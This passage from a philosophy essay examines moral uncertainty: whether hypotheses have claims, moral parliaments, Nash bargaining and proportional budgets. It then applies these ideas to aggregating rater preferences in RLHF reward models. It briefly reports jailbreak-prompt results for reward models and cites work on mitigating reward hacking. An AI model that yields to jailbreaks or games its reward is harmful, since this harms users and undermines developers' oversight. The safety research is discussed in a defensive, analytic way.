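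The extreme form of caution is maximin, which selects C whatever the credences are. As Mongin and Pivato explain, in Rawls's argument for maximin people choose principles of justice without knowing who they are or assigning probabilities to being one person or another. This ignorance prevents them from favouring themselves, as it does for Harsanyi's observer. An agent who relies on her credence of 0.99 in H1 isn't favouring herself, so the argument gives her no reason to ignore her evidence.

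### Compensation and consent

Suppose another option would give Ann 16 and Ben nothing. If Ann can transfer 7 units to Ben without loss, they end up with 9 and 7, and both do better than under C. Ben has no complaint about the transfer, because he has received more than he gave up.

If the columns are hypotheses with credences of one half each, the same option has an expectation of 8. The agent may be able to modify it so that it is worth 9 on H1 and 7 on H2, which keeps the expectation at 8 and reduces the risk. The lower risk may be a reason to choose the modified option, but the change doesn't benefit H2. For example, someone who is unsure whether eating meat is wrong might eat it and donate to an animal charity. If eating meat is wrong, her donation may make her conduct better overall by helping other animals. It doesn't compensate the animal she ate, and it can't benefit the theory on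 which eating meat is wrong.

People can also consent. If Ann and Ben agree to toss a coin, the loser has less to complain about, having accepted the risk. Ben might even tell the official to choose A. Rawls bases justice on what people would agree to as equals, so it matters to him that an official can't simply agree on Ben's behalf. An agent can't ask H2 to accept a risk and doesn't need its permission to act against it. If her hypotheses concern her own good, only her own consent matters.

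### The no-claims argument

These points support a general argument that hypotheses have no claims:

1. A claim is a reason to favour someone that we owe to that person. So for there to be an unmet claim, someone has to go without.
2. If the columns are people and the official chooses A, Ben goes without. He gets 0 instead of the 6 he would have had under C, and Ann benefits.
3. If the columns are hypotheses and H1 is correct, A is worth 10. The 0 in H2's column is what A would have been worth if H2 had been correct, so it is nobody's loss.
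4. If H2 is correct, A is worth 0, which is 6 less than C. This loss is real, but the 10 in H1's column is then nobody's gain.
5. So whichever hypothesis is correct, choosing A doesn't take anything from one party to benefit another, and H1 and H2 have no competing claims for the agent to settle fairly.

The argument rules out only one reason for choosing C, which is that C treats the two hypotheses more fairly. The agent may still choose C because she thinks H2 more probable than she did at first, or because she wants to avoid the risk of getting 0.

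It also doesn't depend on one particular account of what makes persons separate. *Competing Claims and the Separateness of Persons* (2022) argues that the debate between prioritarians and defenders of competing claims misuses the idea of separateness. It claims that the case against prioritarianism really relies on intuitions about the worse off, and that the method of comparing claims in pairs comes from an argument about equality by Thomas Nagel. If that is right, one can believe in competing claims without appealing to the separateness of persons. But caring about the worse off or about equality still means caring about beings whose lives can go well or badly, and H1 and H2 don't have lives.

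### Claimants who may not exist

The best reply to the no-claims argument is that some hypotheses are about claims. Suppose an agent is unsure whether chickens are persons. On H1 they aren't, and nobody owes them anything. On H2 they are, and their claims are as strong as a human's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, what people should eat may depend on how they deal with this kind of uncertainty. If H2 is correct and the agent has a chicken killed for dinner, a person dies so that someone can have a slightly better meal. So the low number in H2's column represents a loss to a particular being, who may have a claim.

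The reply does show that fairness can matter under moral uncertainty. However, the claim would belong to the chicken and not to H2, so it belongs among the things that determine how options score on H2. For example, suppose the agent has one dose of a drug that can save either a human or a chicken. On H1, saving the human is worth 10 and saving the chicken is worth nothing. On H2, saving either is worth 10, and tossing a fair coin to decide adds 2 because both have an equal claim. If p is her credence in H2, giving the dose to the human is worth 10 on either hypothesis. Tossing the coin is worth 5 on H1 and 12 on H2, so its expectation is

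(1 − p) × 5 + p × 12 = 5 + 7p.

This exceeds 10 only if p is above about 0.71. With a credence of 0.1 in H2 she should give the dose to the human, and with a credence of 0.9 she should toss the coin. Unlike the toss between A and B, this one can be worth making, because the chicken may be someone who deserves a chance.

This calculation discounts a possible claim by the probability that it exists, which is a natural proposal but not the only one. In *One by one*, Steuwer defends a version of contractualism, the view that we must be able to justify our acts to each person they affect. This version discounts risks only by their objective probability. If we tried to extend it to chickens, their claims would count fully if H2 is correct and not at all if H1 is, because whether chickens are persons is not a matter of chance. That doesn't help someone who doesn't know which hypothesis is correct.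 But if she gave every possible claim its full weight, a tiny credence that plants are persons would have as much influence as certainty.

Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey describe a case that bears on whether priority can apply between possible people when only one of them will exist. A couple will have one child, and a boy and a girl are equally likely. You can help the couple move to one of two places. In the first, the child will have a well-being of 60 whichever sex it is. In the second, a girl will have 40 and a boy will have 80. The expected well-being is 60 either way, and because only one child will exist, neither choice can create inequality between the girl and the boy. Even so, Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey think it is clear that you should choose the first place, because raising the girl's well-being from 40 to 60 matters more than raising the boy's from 60 to 80.

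They reach a different verdict when both possibilities concern the same person. Suppose Io can have either 60 for certain or a gamble with equal chances of 40 and slightly more than 80. They think you should choose the gamble, because it has a higher expected value for her and affects nobody else. They object to the form of prioritarianism that gives priority to low levels of well-being even within Io's life, because it might favor the certain 60.

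So it isn't enough to know that the columns are alternative possibilities. Suppose two hypotheses disagree about what is good for Io. One treatment is worth 60 to her on both, and another is worth 40 on one and 82 on the other. If the hypotheses are equally likely, the second treatment has an expectation of 61, so by Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey's reasoning about Io, the agent should choose it. Suppose instead that on one hypothesis only fish have claims, and on the other only crabs do. One policy gives both kinds of animal a well-being of 60, and another gives fish 40 and crabs 82. The possible claimants are now different beings, as the boy and the girl are, so anyone who gives the girl priority has some reason to choose the first policy. That reason comes from the fish and crabs, and would not apply to hypotheses about one individual's good.

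Philosophers disagree about how to justify priority for possible people. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey defend an egalitarian view that considers both how well a person's life actually goes and how well it could be expected to go, given that she exists. *Priority, not equality, for possible people* (2017) rejects their answer and proposes a "person-affecting" prioritarianism instead. *Equality or priority about competing claims?* (2022) argues that the egalitarian version of the Competing Claims View fails for people who may never exist, and that the prioritarian version is implausible in some single-person cases. The debate is still active. In June, Harvard (2026) announced an article by the philosopher David O'Brien about Michael Otsuka's argument that prioritarians can explain such judgments and egalitarians can't.

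The difficulty for egalitarians also affects claims that depend on a hypothesis. If the strength of a chicken's claim depends on how badly off it is compared with other claimants, we can compare them only by assuming that H2 is correct, because the chicken isn't a claimant if H1 is correct. So it makes sense to work out the strength of everyone's claims separately on each hypothesis before considering how probable the hypotheses are. A problem remains if, on H2, a claim is a right that no benefit to others can outweigh, as Rawls thinks some rights are. Any credence in H2, however small, might then determine the decision, which would be another case of fanaticism.

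We should also take possible claimants seriously because they may be harmed by risks taken for someone else's benefit. When the hypotheses concern the agent's own good, she can tell herself that choosing A was the best she could do for herself given her credences. A diner who relies on a credence of 0.9 that chickens aren't persons can't justify her choice to the chicken this way. If she is wrong, the chicken bears all the harm from a risk she took for her own benefit, much as Chelsey does in the gamble for Dave's sake. The chicken's case may even be worse, since Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey consider only benefits and set aside harms, which they say there may be special reason to avoid. On H2, then, eating the chicken may be wrong partly because the diner risked harming it for her own benefit, and the choiceworthiness of eating it on H2 should be lower for that reason.

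## Bargaining and parliaments of hypotheses

Hypotheses have no claims, but several philosophers have proposed that an uncertain agent should decide as if her hypotheses had representatives who could bargain. Each imaginary representative tries to get the agent to act on one hypothesis, and the agent does whatever they settle on. Defenders of these proposals think the result is a good answer to the agent's problem, but they give different reasons for this and assume different starting points for the negotiation.

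The table of four options shows how the proposals differ. The options' scores on H1 and H2 are (10, 0) for A, (0, 10) for B, (6, 6) for C and (5, 5) for D. The agent's credences are again 0.7 in H1 and 0.3 in H2, so A has the highest expected choiceworthiness, at 7.

### A parliament of delegates

Nick Bostrom suggested a *moral parliament* in 2006, and Newberry and Ord develop the idea in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021). Each hypothesis has delegates in proportion to the agent's credence in it, so H1 has 70 and H2 has 30. The delegates negotiate, trade votes, suggest new options and then vote. Newberry and Ord favour *proportional chances voting*, in which an option with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of winning. This lottery gives even a large majority a reason to offer the minority something in return for its votes, whereas H1's delegates could ignore everyone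 else if the option with the most votes always won.

Newberry and Ord give the example of Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40% credence that only human welfare matters, which favours the pie, and 30% that the welfare of pigs matters but that of clams doesn't, which favours the linguine. She has 10% credence that all animals' welfare matters, which favours the curry, and 20% in an absolute ban on eating pork, which permits both the linguine and the curry. The views that permit the curry have only 30% of her credence, while those that permit the linguine have 50%. But no delegate would strongly object to the curry, so they think the parliament would probably choose it. They think maximising expected choiceworthiness would probably favour it too.

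In the table, if the delegates make no deal, A has a 70% chance of winning and B has a 30% chance. This *random dictator* lottery is worth 7 on H1 and 3 on H2, so its expected choiceworthiness is 0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × 3 = 5.8. H1's delegates would reject C, which is worth only 6 to them. But both sides would prefer a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of C to the random dictator lottery, because that mix is worth 7.6 on H1 and 3.6 on H2.

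A lottery can also select an option that almost nobody supports. To prevent this, Newberry and Ord suggest that the delegates believe a lottery will decide, while the agent actually takes the option with the most votes. If the delegates agreed on the 40–60 deal, she would choose C. But on H1, C is worth less than making no deal, and if H1's delegates had known the real rule, they would have voted for A and won. Real delegates would eventually notice this deception and object to it. Although imaginary delegates can't object, their agreement no longer supports C, because H1's delegates would never have agreed to C.

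Newberry and Ord argue for the analogy on the grounds that real parliaments balance competing interests and reconcile deep differences in values. But they also show that most other rules can be described as parliaments. For example, My Favourite Theory is a parliament where the largest party has absolute power, and maximising expected choiceworthiness is one with a form of range voting and no deals. So calling a rule a parliament does little to support it, and we have to ask what is good about the particular bargaining it involves.

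### Nash bargaining and its fallback

John Nash's theory of bargaining, from 1950, makes the negotiation precise. It requires a *disagreement point*, which is what each party gets if the talks fail. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, apply a version of the theory in which credences determine the parties' influence. If d₁ and d₂ are the scores at the disagreement point, the agent considers only options that are at least that good on both hypotheses, and chooses the one with the largest value of

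(v₁(X) − d₁)^p₁ × (v₂(X) − d₂)^p₂.

She may also choose lotteries, whose value on each hypothesis is their expected score. Suppose she chooses C with probability t and A otherwise. This lottery is worth 10 − 4t on H1 and 6t on H2. With a disagreement point of (0, 0), the product is (10 − 4t)^0.7 × (6t)^0.3, which is largest when t is 0.75. The solution is a 25% chance of A and a 75% chance of C, worth (7, 4.5).

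The point (0, 0) combines the worst available score on each hypothesis, although no single option produces it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also consider using the random dictator lottery or the result of doing nothing as the disagreement point. If D is the option of doing nothing, the latter gives (5, 5).

| Rule | Choice | Value on H1 | Value on H2 | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
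| Maximise expected choiceworthiness | A | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Random dictator | 70% A, 30% B | 7 | 3 | 5.8 |
| Nash from (0, 0) | 25% A, 75% C | 7 | 4.5 | 6.25 |
| Nash from (7, 3) | 42.5% A, 57.5% C | 7.7 | 3.45 | 6.425 |
| Nash from (5, 5) | 4% A, 96% C | 6.17 | 5.75 | 6.04 |

The probability of C ranges from 57.5% to 96%, although the agent's credences and options stay the same. If Ann and Ben were bargaining, we could find the correct disagreement point by asking what would happen if they walked away. We can't do this for theories, because talk of bargaining between them is, as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say, "only metaphorical". Greaves and Cotton-Barratt would instead choose whichever disagreement point makes the bargaining theory's advice most satisfactory. But then we need a standard for judging that advice, which the bargaining does not provide.

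### What the lower expectation buys

In the table, Nash bargaining yields between 0.575 and about 0.96 units less expected choiceworthiness than choosing A. Its defenders think it in return protects against fanaticism, in which a very improbable hypothesis with enormous stakes determines the decision.

On H3, which has a credence of 0.001, D is worth 3,000 and everything else is worth 0. Maximising expected choiceworthiness selects D. Nash bargaining, with the worst score on each hypothesis as the disagreement point, gives D a probability of only 0.6%, and would still do so if D were worth 3 million on H3. This is because multiplying all of a hypothesis's scores by 1,000, including its score at the disagreement point, multiplies the Nash product by the same factor for every option, so their order doesn't change.

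This protection against fanaticism fails for some disagreement points. Suppose the agent has a credence of 0.99 in one hypothesis and 0.01 in another, and her only options are worth (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the disagreement point is (−200, 0), the Nash solution is the second option, with certainty. Disagreement is so bad according to the first hypothesis that, in the model, its representative accepts almost any deal. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt derive the general condition for such cases, and they doubt that fanaticism is clearly objectionable or that we can reasonably avoid it. Newberry and Ord report a result by Nick Beckstead that any way of dealing with uncertainty is reckless about tiny probabilities, too timid about them, or intransitive.

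A second advantage of bargaining is that it doesn't need intertheoretic comparisons. The losses in the table exist only if H1 and H2 share a unit. If they don't, an expected choiceworthiness of 7 for A is meaningless, and the agent gives up nothing measurable by bargaining.

But this doesn't explain why she should choose a lottery. Suppose there is a correct exchange rate between H1 and H2 that she doesn't know. Whatever the rate is, either A or C has at least as much expected choiceworthiness as a lottery between them. The lottery also doesn't make her safer, because she still ends up with A or C.

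Greaves and Cotton-Barratt trace this behaviour to an unusual kind of risk aversion. Suppose there are two equally likely states of the world and two equally likely hypotheses, and write an option's values under the two hypotheses as a pair. Option *a* is worth (2, 1) in the first state and (1, 2) in the second, while option *b* is worth (2, 1) in both. Each option has an even chance of being worth 2 or 1, so they are equally risky. But with a disagreement point of (0, 0), the Nash product is 1.5 for *a* and about 1.41 for *b*. The rule first averages over the states within each hypothesis, then applies risk aversion only to differences between those averages. For the same reason, it violates the independence axiom, as does the rule discussed earlier that takes a square root after averaging within each hypothesis.

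Variance normalisation also works when no comparisons between the hypotheses are given. The columns for H1 and H2 contain the same four numbers, so normalising them changes nothing and the agent chooses A. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt therefore treat this kind of normalisation as the main rival to bargaining. In 2019 they tentatively judged bargaining to be worse than at least one form of it. In the version published in 2024, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, they leave open which is better.

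Their most serious objection concerns how we divide up decisions. Jenny can kill one person or let two die, and she can give $1 million to reduce the risk of human extinction or to help homeless people. She is evenly divided between total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. In each pair below, the first number is the value under utilitarianism.

| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | (10, −10) | (9, 9) |
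| Help homeless people | (−9, −9) | (−10, 10) |

If Jenny considers both choices together, the Nash solution with the lowest scores as the disagreement point is to let two die and reduce extinction risk, which is nearly the best combination on both hypotheses. If she considers each choice separately, the solution is to toss a coin for each. Each of the four combinations then has a probability of 25%, and the expected value is 0 on both hypotheses, 9 less than when she considers the choices together.

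This is a limited kind of sensitivity to stakes. The donation is much more important than the killing under utilitarianism, and the reverse is true under common-sense morality, so each theory prevails on the choice where it has more at stake. This requires no comparison between the theories, but Jenny has to consider the choices together to benefit. The moral parliament faces the same difficulty. Newberry and Ord say the problem disappears only if the delegates settle every choice in the agent's life at once, which is far too complicated to be useful.

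### Dividing a budget by credence

Other philosophers start with a fairly common intuition about donations. Lloyd, in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, describes a banker with a credence of 0.6 in a theory that strongly favours global health charities and 0.4 in one that strongly favours helping future generations. It seems reasonable for her to give 60% of her donations to the first cause and 40% to the second. But suppose that each theory considers a dollar for its own cause worth five dollars for the other, and that the theories share a unit. If she gives h per cent to global health, the expected choiceworthiness is

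0.6 × (100 + 4h) + 0.4 × (500 − 4h) = 260 + 0.8h.

She should therefore give everything to global health, for an expected value of 340. A 60–40 split is worth 308.

To justify the split, Lloyd compares moral uncertainty to scarcity. People want more resources than there are, and a market deals with this by giving everyone property and letting them trade. In his model, each theory has a representative who owns a share of the agent's money equal to the agent's credence in that theory. The representatives of the banker's two theories have no reason to trade, so each spends their share on their own cause. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, independently proposed a similar division. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, develop it into Moral Marketplace Theory, which uses the proportional split as the disagreement point and the Nash solution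 to determine any trades.

One of their cases shows why the representatives sometimes trade. Jane is evenly divided between total utilitarianism, on which she should fund a fertility programme, and anti-natalism, on which she should fund contraception. If she splits her money between the two programmes, they cancel out, which is worth 0 on both theories. Spending it all on malaria nets is worth 3 on both, so the representatives agree to that. If the theories share a unit, expected choiceworthiness also favours the nets as long as her credence in each theory is below 0.65. If her credence in one theory is above 0.65, it favours that theory's programme.

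Lloyd chose shares of resources over Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's model partly because, in their model, a theory can lose influence by being averse to risk. Suppose the banker's health theory values a donation of h per cent at √(h/100), while the other theory is neutral about risk. The health theory's representative then values a 60% chance of receiving everything the same as a certain 36%. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's rule, starting from the random dictator point, gives global health only about half of the money. Lloyd sees no reason why a theory's attitude to risk should affect the banker's donations in this way, although it makes sense that real people who fear a breakdown in talks accept worse terms.

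Many choices involve no resources that an agent can divide. For these, Kaczmarek and colleagues give each representative a lottery ticket with a chance of winning equal to the agent's credence in that representative's theory. In one case, 10 giraffes are trapped in one mineshaft and 20 canaries in another, and floodwater is rising. The agent gives equal credence to a view on which a canary matters as much as a giraffe and a view on which it matters a quarter as much.

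| Option | Equal status | Lower status for canaries |
|---|---|---|
| Save the giraffes | 10 | 10 |
| Save the canaries | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither shaft | 18 | 9 |

A coin toss between the two rescues is worth 15 on the first view and 7.5 on the second. Blocking neither shaft saves 6 giraffes and 12 canaries, which is worth 18 on the first view and 9 on the second, so the representatives agree to it. (Kaczmarek and colleagues list these values as 16 and 8, which don't match the numbers of animals but would lead to the same agreement.) Maximising expected choiceworthiness also favours blocking neither shaft, which has an expected choiceworthiness of 13.5, compared with 12.5 for saving the canaries.

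Where no deal is possible, the agent must actually hold the lottery. Suppose she has a credence of 0.1 that she should push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two others, and 0.9 that doing so would violate his rights. The lottery gives her a 10% chance of pushing him. One of the three authors finds this plausible, and another finds it "wildly unattractive". They suggest the agent could instead take whichever option has the highest probability after bargaining, but this has the same drawback as Newberry and Ord's hidden rule. In the table of four options, Moral Marketplace Theory produces a 62.5% chance of C, so the agent would choose C, even though C is worse than no deal on H1.

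The three authors use equal exponents in the Nash formula, so credences affect only the disagreement point. Their rule therefore fails the splitting test. If we split H1 into two identical versions with a credence of 0.35 each, H1 has two representatives, and the probability of C falls from 62.5% to about 58.3%. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's version passes the test, because multiplying two identical scores, each raised to the power 0.35, gives the same result as raising one of them to the power 0.7.

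Their claim that the theory prevents morality from becoming too demanding has a more serious problem. George can spend his savings on a car or on saving a child's life. He is confident in common-sense morality, which permits either, but has some credence in a utilitarian view on which buying the car is seriously wrong. The common-sense representative is indifferent to how George spends its share of the money, so Kaczmarek and colleagues allow him to put that share towards the car. But if common-sense morality is indifferent between the two options, giving the money away is as good on that view and better on the other, so statewise dominance rules out buying the car. If common-sense morality instead includes reasons for George to favour himself, it isn't indifferent, and the case has to be described differently.

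### Do the shares belong to anyone?

The market analogy depends on ownership. Ben can spend his own money as he likes, so he has a fallback if Ann refuses to trade, and it would be unjust to take his money just because Ann's plans have a higher expected value. The banker owns all of her money, so giving everything to global health takes nothing from the other theory. Her credences don't give any future person a better claim to 40% of it. If the other theory is correct, future people may have claims to her help, but nothing would limit those claims to 40%.

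Hypotheses can't defect either. Real parties have to worry that the other side will break its promise, misrepresent what it wants or leave. This gives each side bargaining power, so an agreement among people often has to offer something to everyone. H2 can't refuse to cooperate if the agent chooses A, and it can't make C more valuable by withholding something.

The Nash solution also tends to share gains, which Kaczmarek and colleagues consider attractive. It ranks an option that gives two parties gains of 4 each above one that gives them 2 and 6, because the product of the gains is 16 rather than 12. Among people, this could be a reasonable way to divide the benefits of cooperation. For an agent with equal credence in two hypotheses and a common unit of value, both options have an expected gain of 4. Only one hypothesis is correct, so fairness gives no reason to divide the gain equally between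 them. Without a common unit, we can't even say that two gains of 4 are equal.

A charity whose departments control their own budgets fits the model much better. Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods*, the guide to a tool for comparing such rules, separates the question of whether a model represents the decision-maker accurately from the question of whether it produces good decisions. The guide describes bargaining as a fairly literal account of groups, but calls it odd to treat one person's beliefs as if each controlled part of her actions. Some organisations divide money between worldviews. Kaczmarek and colleagues cite the billions of dollars promised by the philanthropists Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, whose grant-making organisation, Open Philanthropy, used an approach called "worldview diversification". If the worldviews have supporters on the staff, a proportional budget may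 prevent conflict between them or treat them fairly, but neither reason applies to an individual donor.

The intuition behind the 60–40 split might still be evidence that proportional division is right. Lloyd himself gives a reason for caution. When a pension provider offers four bond funds and one share fund, people often put four-fifths of their savings into bonds. If the provider offers four share funds and one bond fund, similar people put four-fifths into shares. They seem to be following a crude habit of dividing their money evenly among the funds. Lloyd replies that his intuition about donations survives reflection much better than any he has about dividing money when only the facts are uncertain.

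Diminishing returns could also explain some of the appeal. If the value of giving to each cause is the square root of the amount given, as Rethink Priorities' tool assumes by default, and each theory values only its own cause, then maximising expected choiceworthiness gives about 69% to global health and 31% to future generations. So a donor who wants to split her donations may be responding to the diminishing returns of real charities. To test the intuition for proportional shares, we would have to ask people about a budget small enough that returns don't diminish, and whether they would be as happy to give it all to one cause, chosen by a 60–40 lottery, as to split it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt expect that most people who want to split would be less happy with the lottery, and they count this against the Nash approach, which treats the two as equally good. Lloyd isn't sure he shares their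 intuition.

### Delegates as a way to find compromises

A defender could drop the claim that the representatives have rights, and use them only to help the agent think. Newberry and Ord come close to this when they suggest that, even if expected choiceworthiness is the correct standard, consulting an imaginary parliament might lead to better decisions in practice than trying to calculate it. On this reading, it doesn't matter that H2 has no fallback. An agent who asks what H2's delegates would accept may think of an option like C, which she would have missed by comparing only A and B.

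Newberry and Ord also have a stronger reason for wanting such options. They find it intuitive that when two options are each excellent on one theory and barely acceptable on the other, an option that is moderately good on both theories would be more appropriate than either. Maximising expected choiceworthiness selects such an option only within a limited range of credences. For example, it selects C only when the credence in H1 is between 0.4 and 0.6, and would never select it if C were worth 4 on both hypotheses. But with even credences, preferring a certain 4 to an even chance of 10 or 0 is ordinary caution. Buchak's rule, with the probability squared, gives A a score of 2.5 and so also ranks the certain 4 higher. An agent who wants to be cautious can adopt that rule directly, without asking what a minority of delegates could demand.

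We should therefore judge the device by the options it brings to mind. It would count in its favour if people who imagined delegates regularly found options that were better on all their hypotheses than what they would otherwise have chosen, as the nets are for Jane compared with splitting her money. It would also help if they found the same options whichever disagreement point or voting rule they imagined. It would count against the device if simply telling people to look for options that score well on every hypothesis worked just as well, or if people spent their time working out who would win the negotiation. Rethink Priorities report that bargains are fairly rare in their tool. As a rule of thumb, they expect a compromise only if the shared project is, on each worldview, at least half as promising as that worldview's top project.

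Imaginary delegates can help the agent find C without giving her a reason to choose it. Once she has found it, she can compare it with A herself. If H1 and H2 measure value in the same unit and she is neutral about risk, A is still better by 7 to 6, and she has no reason to change her mind just because H2's delegates would have insisted on C.

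## AI systems that face both disagreement and uncertainty about values

When an AI system learns values from human answers, it is often unclear whether the columns of a table represent people or hypotheses, unlike in the earlier tables. Many developers train chatbots by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a *reward model* learns to predict which response they will prefer, and the developers train the chatbot to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The reward model gives each response a single score even when people's answers conflict.

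### Three explanations for a 70/30 split

Suppose a system has 100 answers to the question of whether response A is better than response B, and 70 of them favour A. At least three things could explain this:

- *Noise*: one person gave all 100 answers. She has a settled preference, but the responses are hard to compare and she gives the wrong answer 30% of the time.
- *Uncertainty*: the answers came from 100 earlier users. The system now has to serve a new user, and it knows only that she resembles them.
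- *Disagreement*: 100 people gave one answer each, and the system has to choose a response for all of them.

A machine could represent all three the same way, with a weight of 0.7 on a value model that favours A and 0.3 on one that favours B. If these models are H1 and H2 from the table of four options, then under H1, A is worth 10, B is worth 0 and C is worth 6. Under H2, A is worth 0, B is worth 10 and C is still worth 6.

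If the split is noise, these weights are badly wrong. Suppose the system starts with even odds on whether the person prefers A or B, and her errors are independent. Each answer for A multiplies the odds that she prefers A by 7/3, and each answer for B divides them by the same factor. After 70 answers for A and 30 for B, the odds are (7/3)⁴⁰, or about 500 trillion to one, so the system should choose A without hedging because of the 30 answers for B.

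If the system doesn't know whether a new user prefers A, 0.7 is a reasonable credence that she does. A then has the higher expected value, but asking her would be better, because a reliable answer would make the earlier users' answers irrelevant.

If the split is disagreement, asking again doesn't help, because the system already has everyone's preferences. A is worth 10 to each of 70 people and nothing to the other 30, for a total of 700, while C is worth 6 to each of the 100, for a total of 600. A utilitarian would therefore choose A. A prioritarian who adds up square roots would choose C, which scores 100√6 ≈ 245 against 70√10 ≈ 221 for A. If people can receive different responses, the system can give A to the 70 and B to the other 30, who each value B at 10, for a total of 1,000.

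Asking the same people twice helps to distinguish noise from disagreement. If everyone has a 70% chance of answering A each time, only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of them will give the same answer twice. If they want different things, nearly all of them will repeat their answer. A dataset with one answer from each person can't show the difference. One of the diagnostics in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) is an inconsistency ratio for annotators, the people who provide the answers. The ratio varies across domains and affects the results of aggregation. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists label noise separately from preference ambiguity, in which several responses may be valid because users want different things.

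### How preference learning combines raters

The usual reward model makes no such distinction. It assumes that each response X has a utility u(X), and that the probability of a rater preferring X to Y is

e^u(X) / (e^u(X) + e^u(Y)).

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that this treats all annotators as if they shared one preference mechanism, and that ignoring their differences can bias the estimated rewards.

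*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) identifies the bias that *hidden context* introduces into a reward model. Hidden context is anything that affects people's answers but that the model doesn't see, such as who the rater is, which criterion she used or whether she was careless. The paper proves that, with unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs, the model ranks responses by their average probability of being preferred to another response. This is the Borda rule, so developers who train a reward model in the usual way are using it to combine raters' preferences, even if they don't intend to.

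Because the rule is sensitive to the set of options, the result here also depends on which responses the developers include in the comparisons. If 70% of raters have the preferences in H1 and 30% have those in H2, adding option E again changes the winner from A to C.

The method handles ordinary noise well. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if the hidden context adds independent random errors with the same distribution for every response, then under a mild further condition the learned ranking matches the ranking by expected utility. But the method can go badly wrong when people disagree. The paper's example is a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for students with low incomes, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

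Suppose that 80% of users have high incomes, and that reading about the grant is worth −1 to each of them and 20 to each of the others. Mentioning the grant then has an average value of 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2, so the chatbot should mention it. If it were worth only 2 to the others, the average would be −0.4 and the chatbot should leave it out. But 80% of raters vote against mentioning it in both cases, so the comparisons are identical. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method can always recover the ranking by expected utility from comparisons alone.

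They also show that Borda in effect replaces each rater's utility for a response with its percentile among all the responses, so a rater who cares enormously about one response has limited influence. This is a defect for low-income students. If the columns are hypotheses, it limits fanaticism but hides real differences in stakes. As in other Borda elections, raters can gain by misreporting their preferences.

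Their alternative, *distributional preference learning*, gives each response a range of possible scores. They tested it on a dataset in which raters had judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, and did not give the model labels showing which was which. In one version of the method, the responses themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data alone, 77% for the harmlessness data alone and 53% for the two combined, so the method had detected the conflict between the two criteria.

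The conflict matters for *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to make a chatbot give a harmful response. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful response to a safe one for 25.1% of jailbreak prompts. Siththaranjan and colleagues then ranked responses by the 1st percentile of their possible scores, which in the second version of their method reduced the rate from 32.1% to 13.4% and left accuracy on helpfulness at 66.2%.

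Such extreme caution is reasonable here because the low scores come from a safety standard that the developers chose. If the low scores came from people, slightly more than 1% of raters could block almost any response. If they came from careless answers, the chatbot would avoid responses merely because they are hard to judge. The method doesn't identify where low scores come from, and it isn't designed to measure uncertainty due to limited data.

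### Measuring uncertainty and disagreement separately

Recent work often divides uncertainty into two kinds. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, so more data reduces it. *Aleatoric* uncertainty is variation in the answers that remains however much data there is.

Researchers often measure epistemic uncertainty by training several models and seeing how much they differ. In an experiment in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), several small reward models shared an underlying language model and preference data. The variance of their scores for a response ranged from 3 to 14, with a mean above 4. The models had learned from the same raters, so the paper attributes the variation to limited data and randomness in training.

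*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) combines a measure of uncertainty with a measure of disagreement. Its method trains several networks to estimate an action's value and collects several people's ratings of the action. It calculates the spread of the estimates and the spread of the ratings separately, then uses both to adjust the action's score.

Treating disagreement as a reason for caution can have odd effects. Suppose a system subtracts a quarter of the standard deviation of people's scores from their average. With 70 people who value A at 10 and 30 who value it at 0, the average is 7 and the standard deviation is about 4.6, so A's adjusted score is about 5.9. Everyone values C at 6, so C wins. That may be a fair compromise, but the system would reach it without considering what anyone is owed. The 2026 method treats people's scores as noisy samples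 of one reward, so it counts the 30 zeros as measurement errors rather than interests the system should take into account.

Comparisons alone give little information about the spread. Suppose X's average score is higher than Y's by m, and the difference between the two scores is normally distributed with standard deviation s. The probability that a rater prefers X then depends only on m/s. A 70% majority fits an advantage of 0.52 with a standard deviation of 1 just as well as an advantage of 5.2 with a standard deviation of 10. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) addresses this by adding coarse quality labels for single responses, such as good, normal or bad. These labels fix points on the scale, so the model can estimate both the average and the spread.

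Neighbouring fields provide the clearest numbers on whether the measures separate the two kinds of uncertainty in practice. These numbers are rank correlations, where 1 means that two measures put cases in the same order and 0 means that they are unrelated.

| Task | Measure | Correlation with annotators' disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Emotions in faces | Aleatoric | 0.657 |
| Emotions in faces | Epistemic | 0.586 |
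| Emotions in text, validation data | Aleatoric | 0.489 to 0.556 |
| Emotions in text, test data | Aleatoric | 0.336 to 0.417 |

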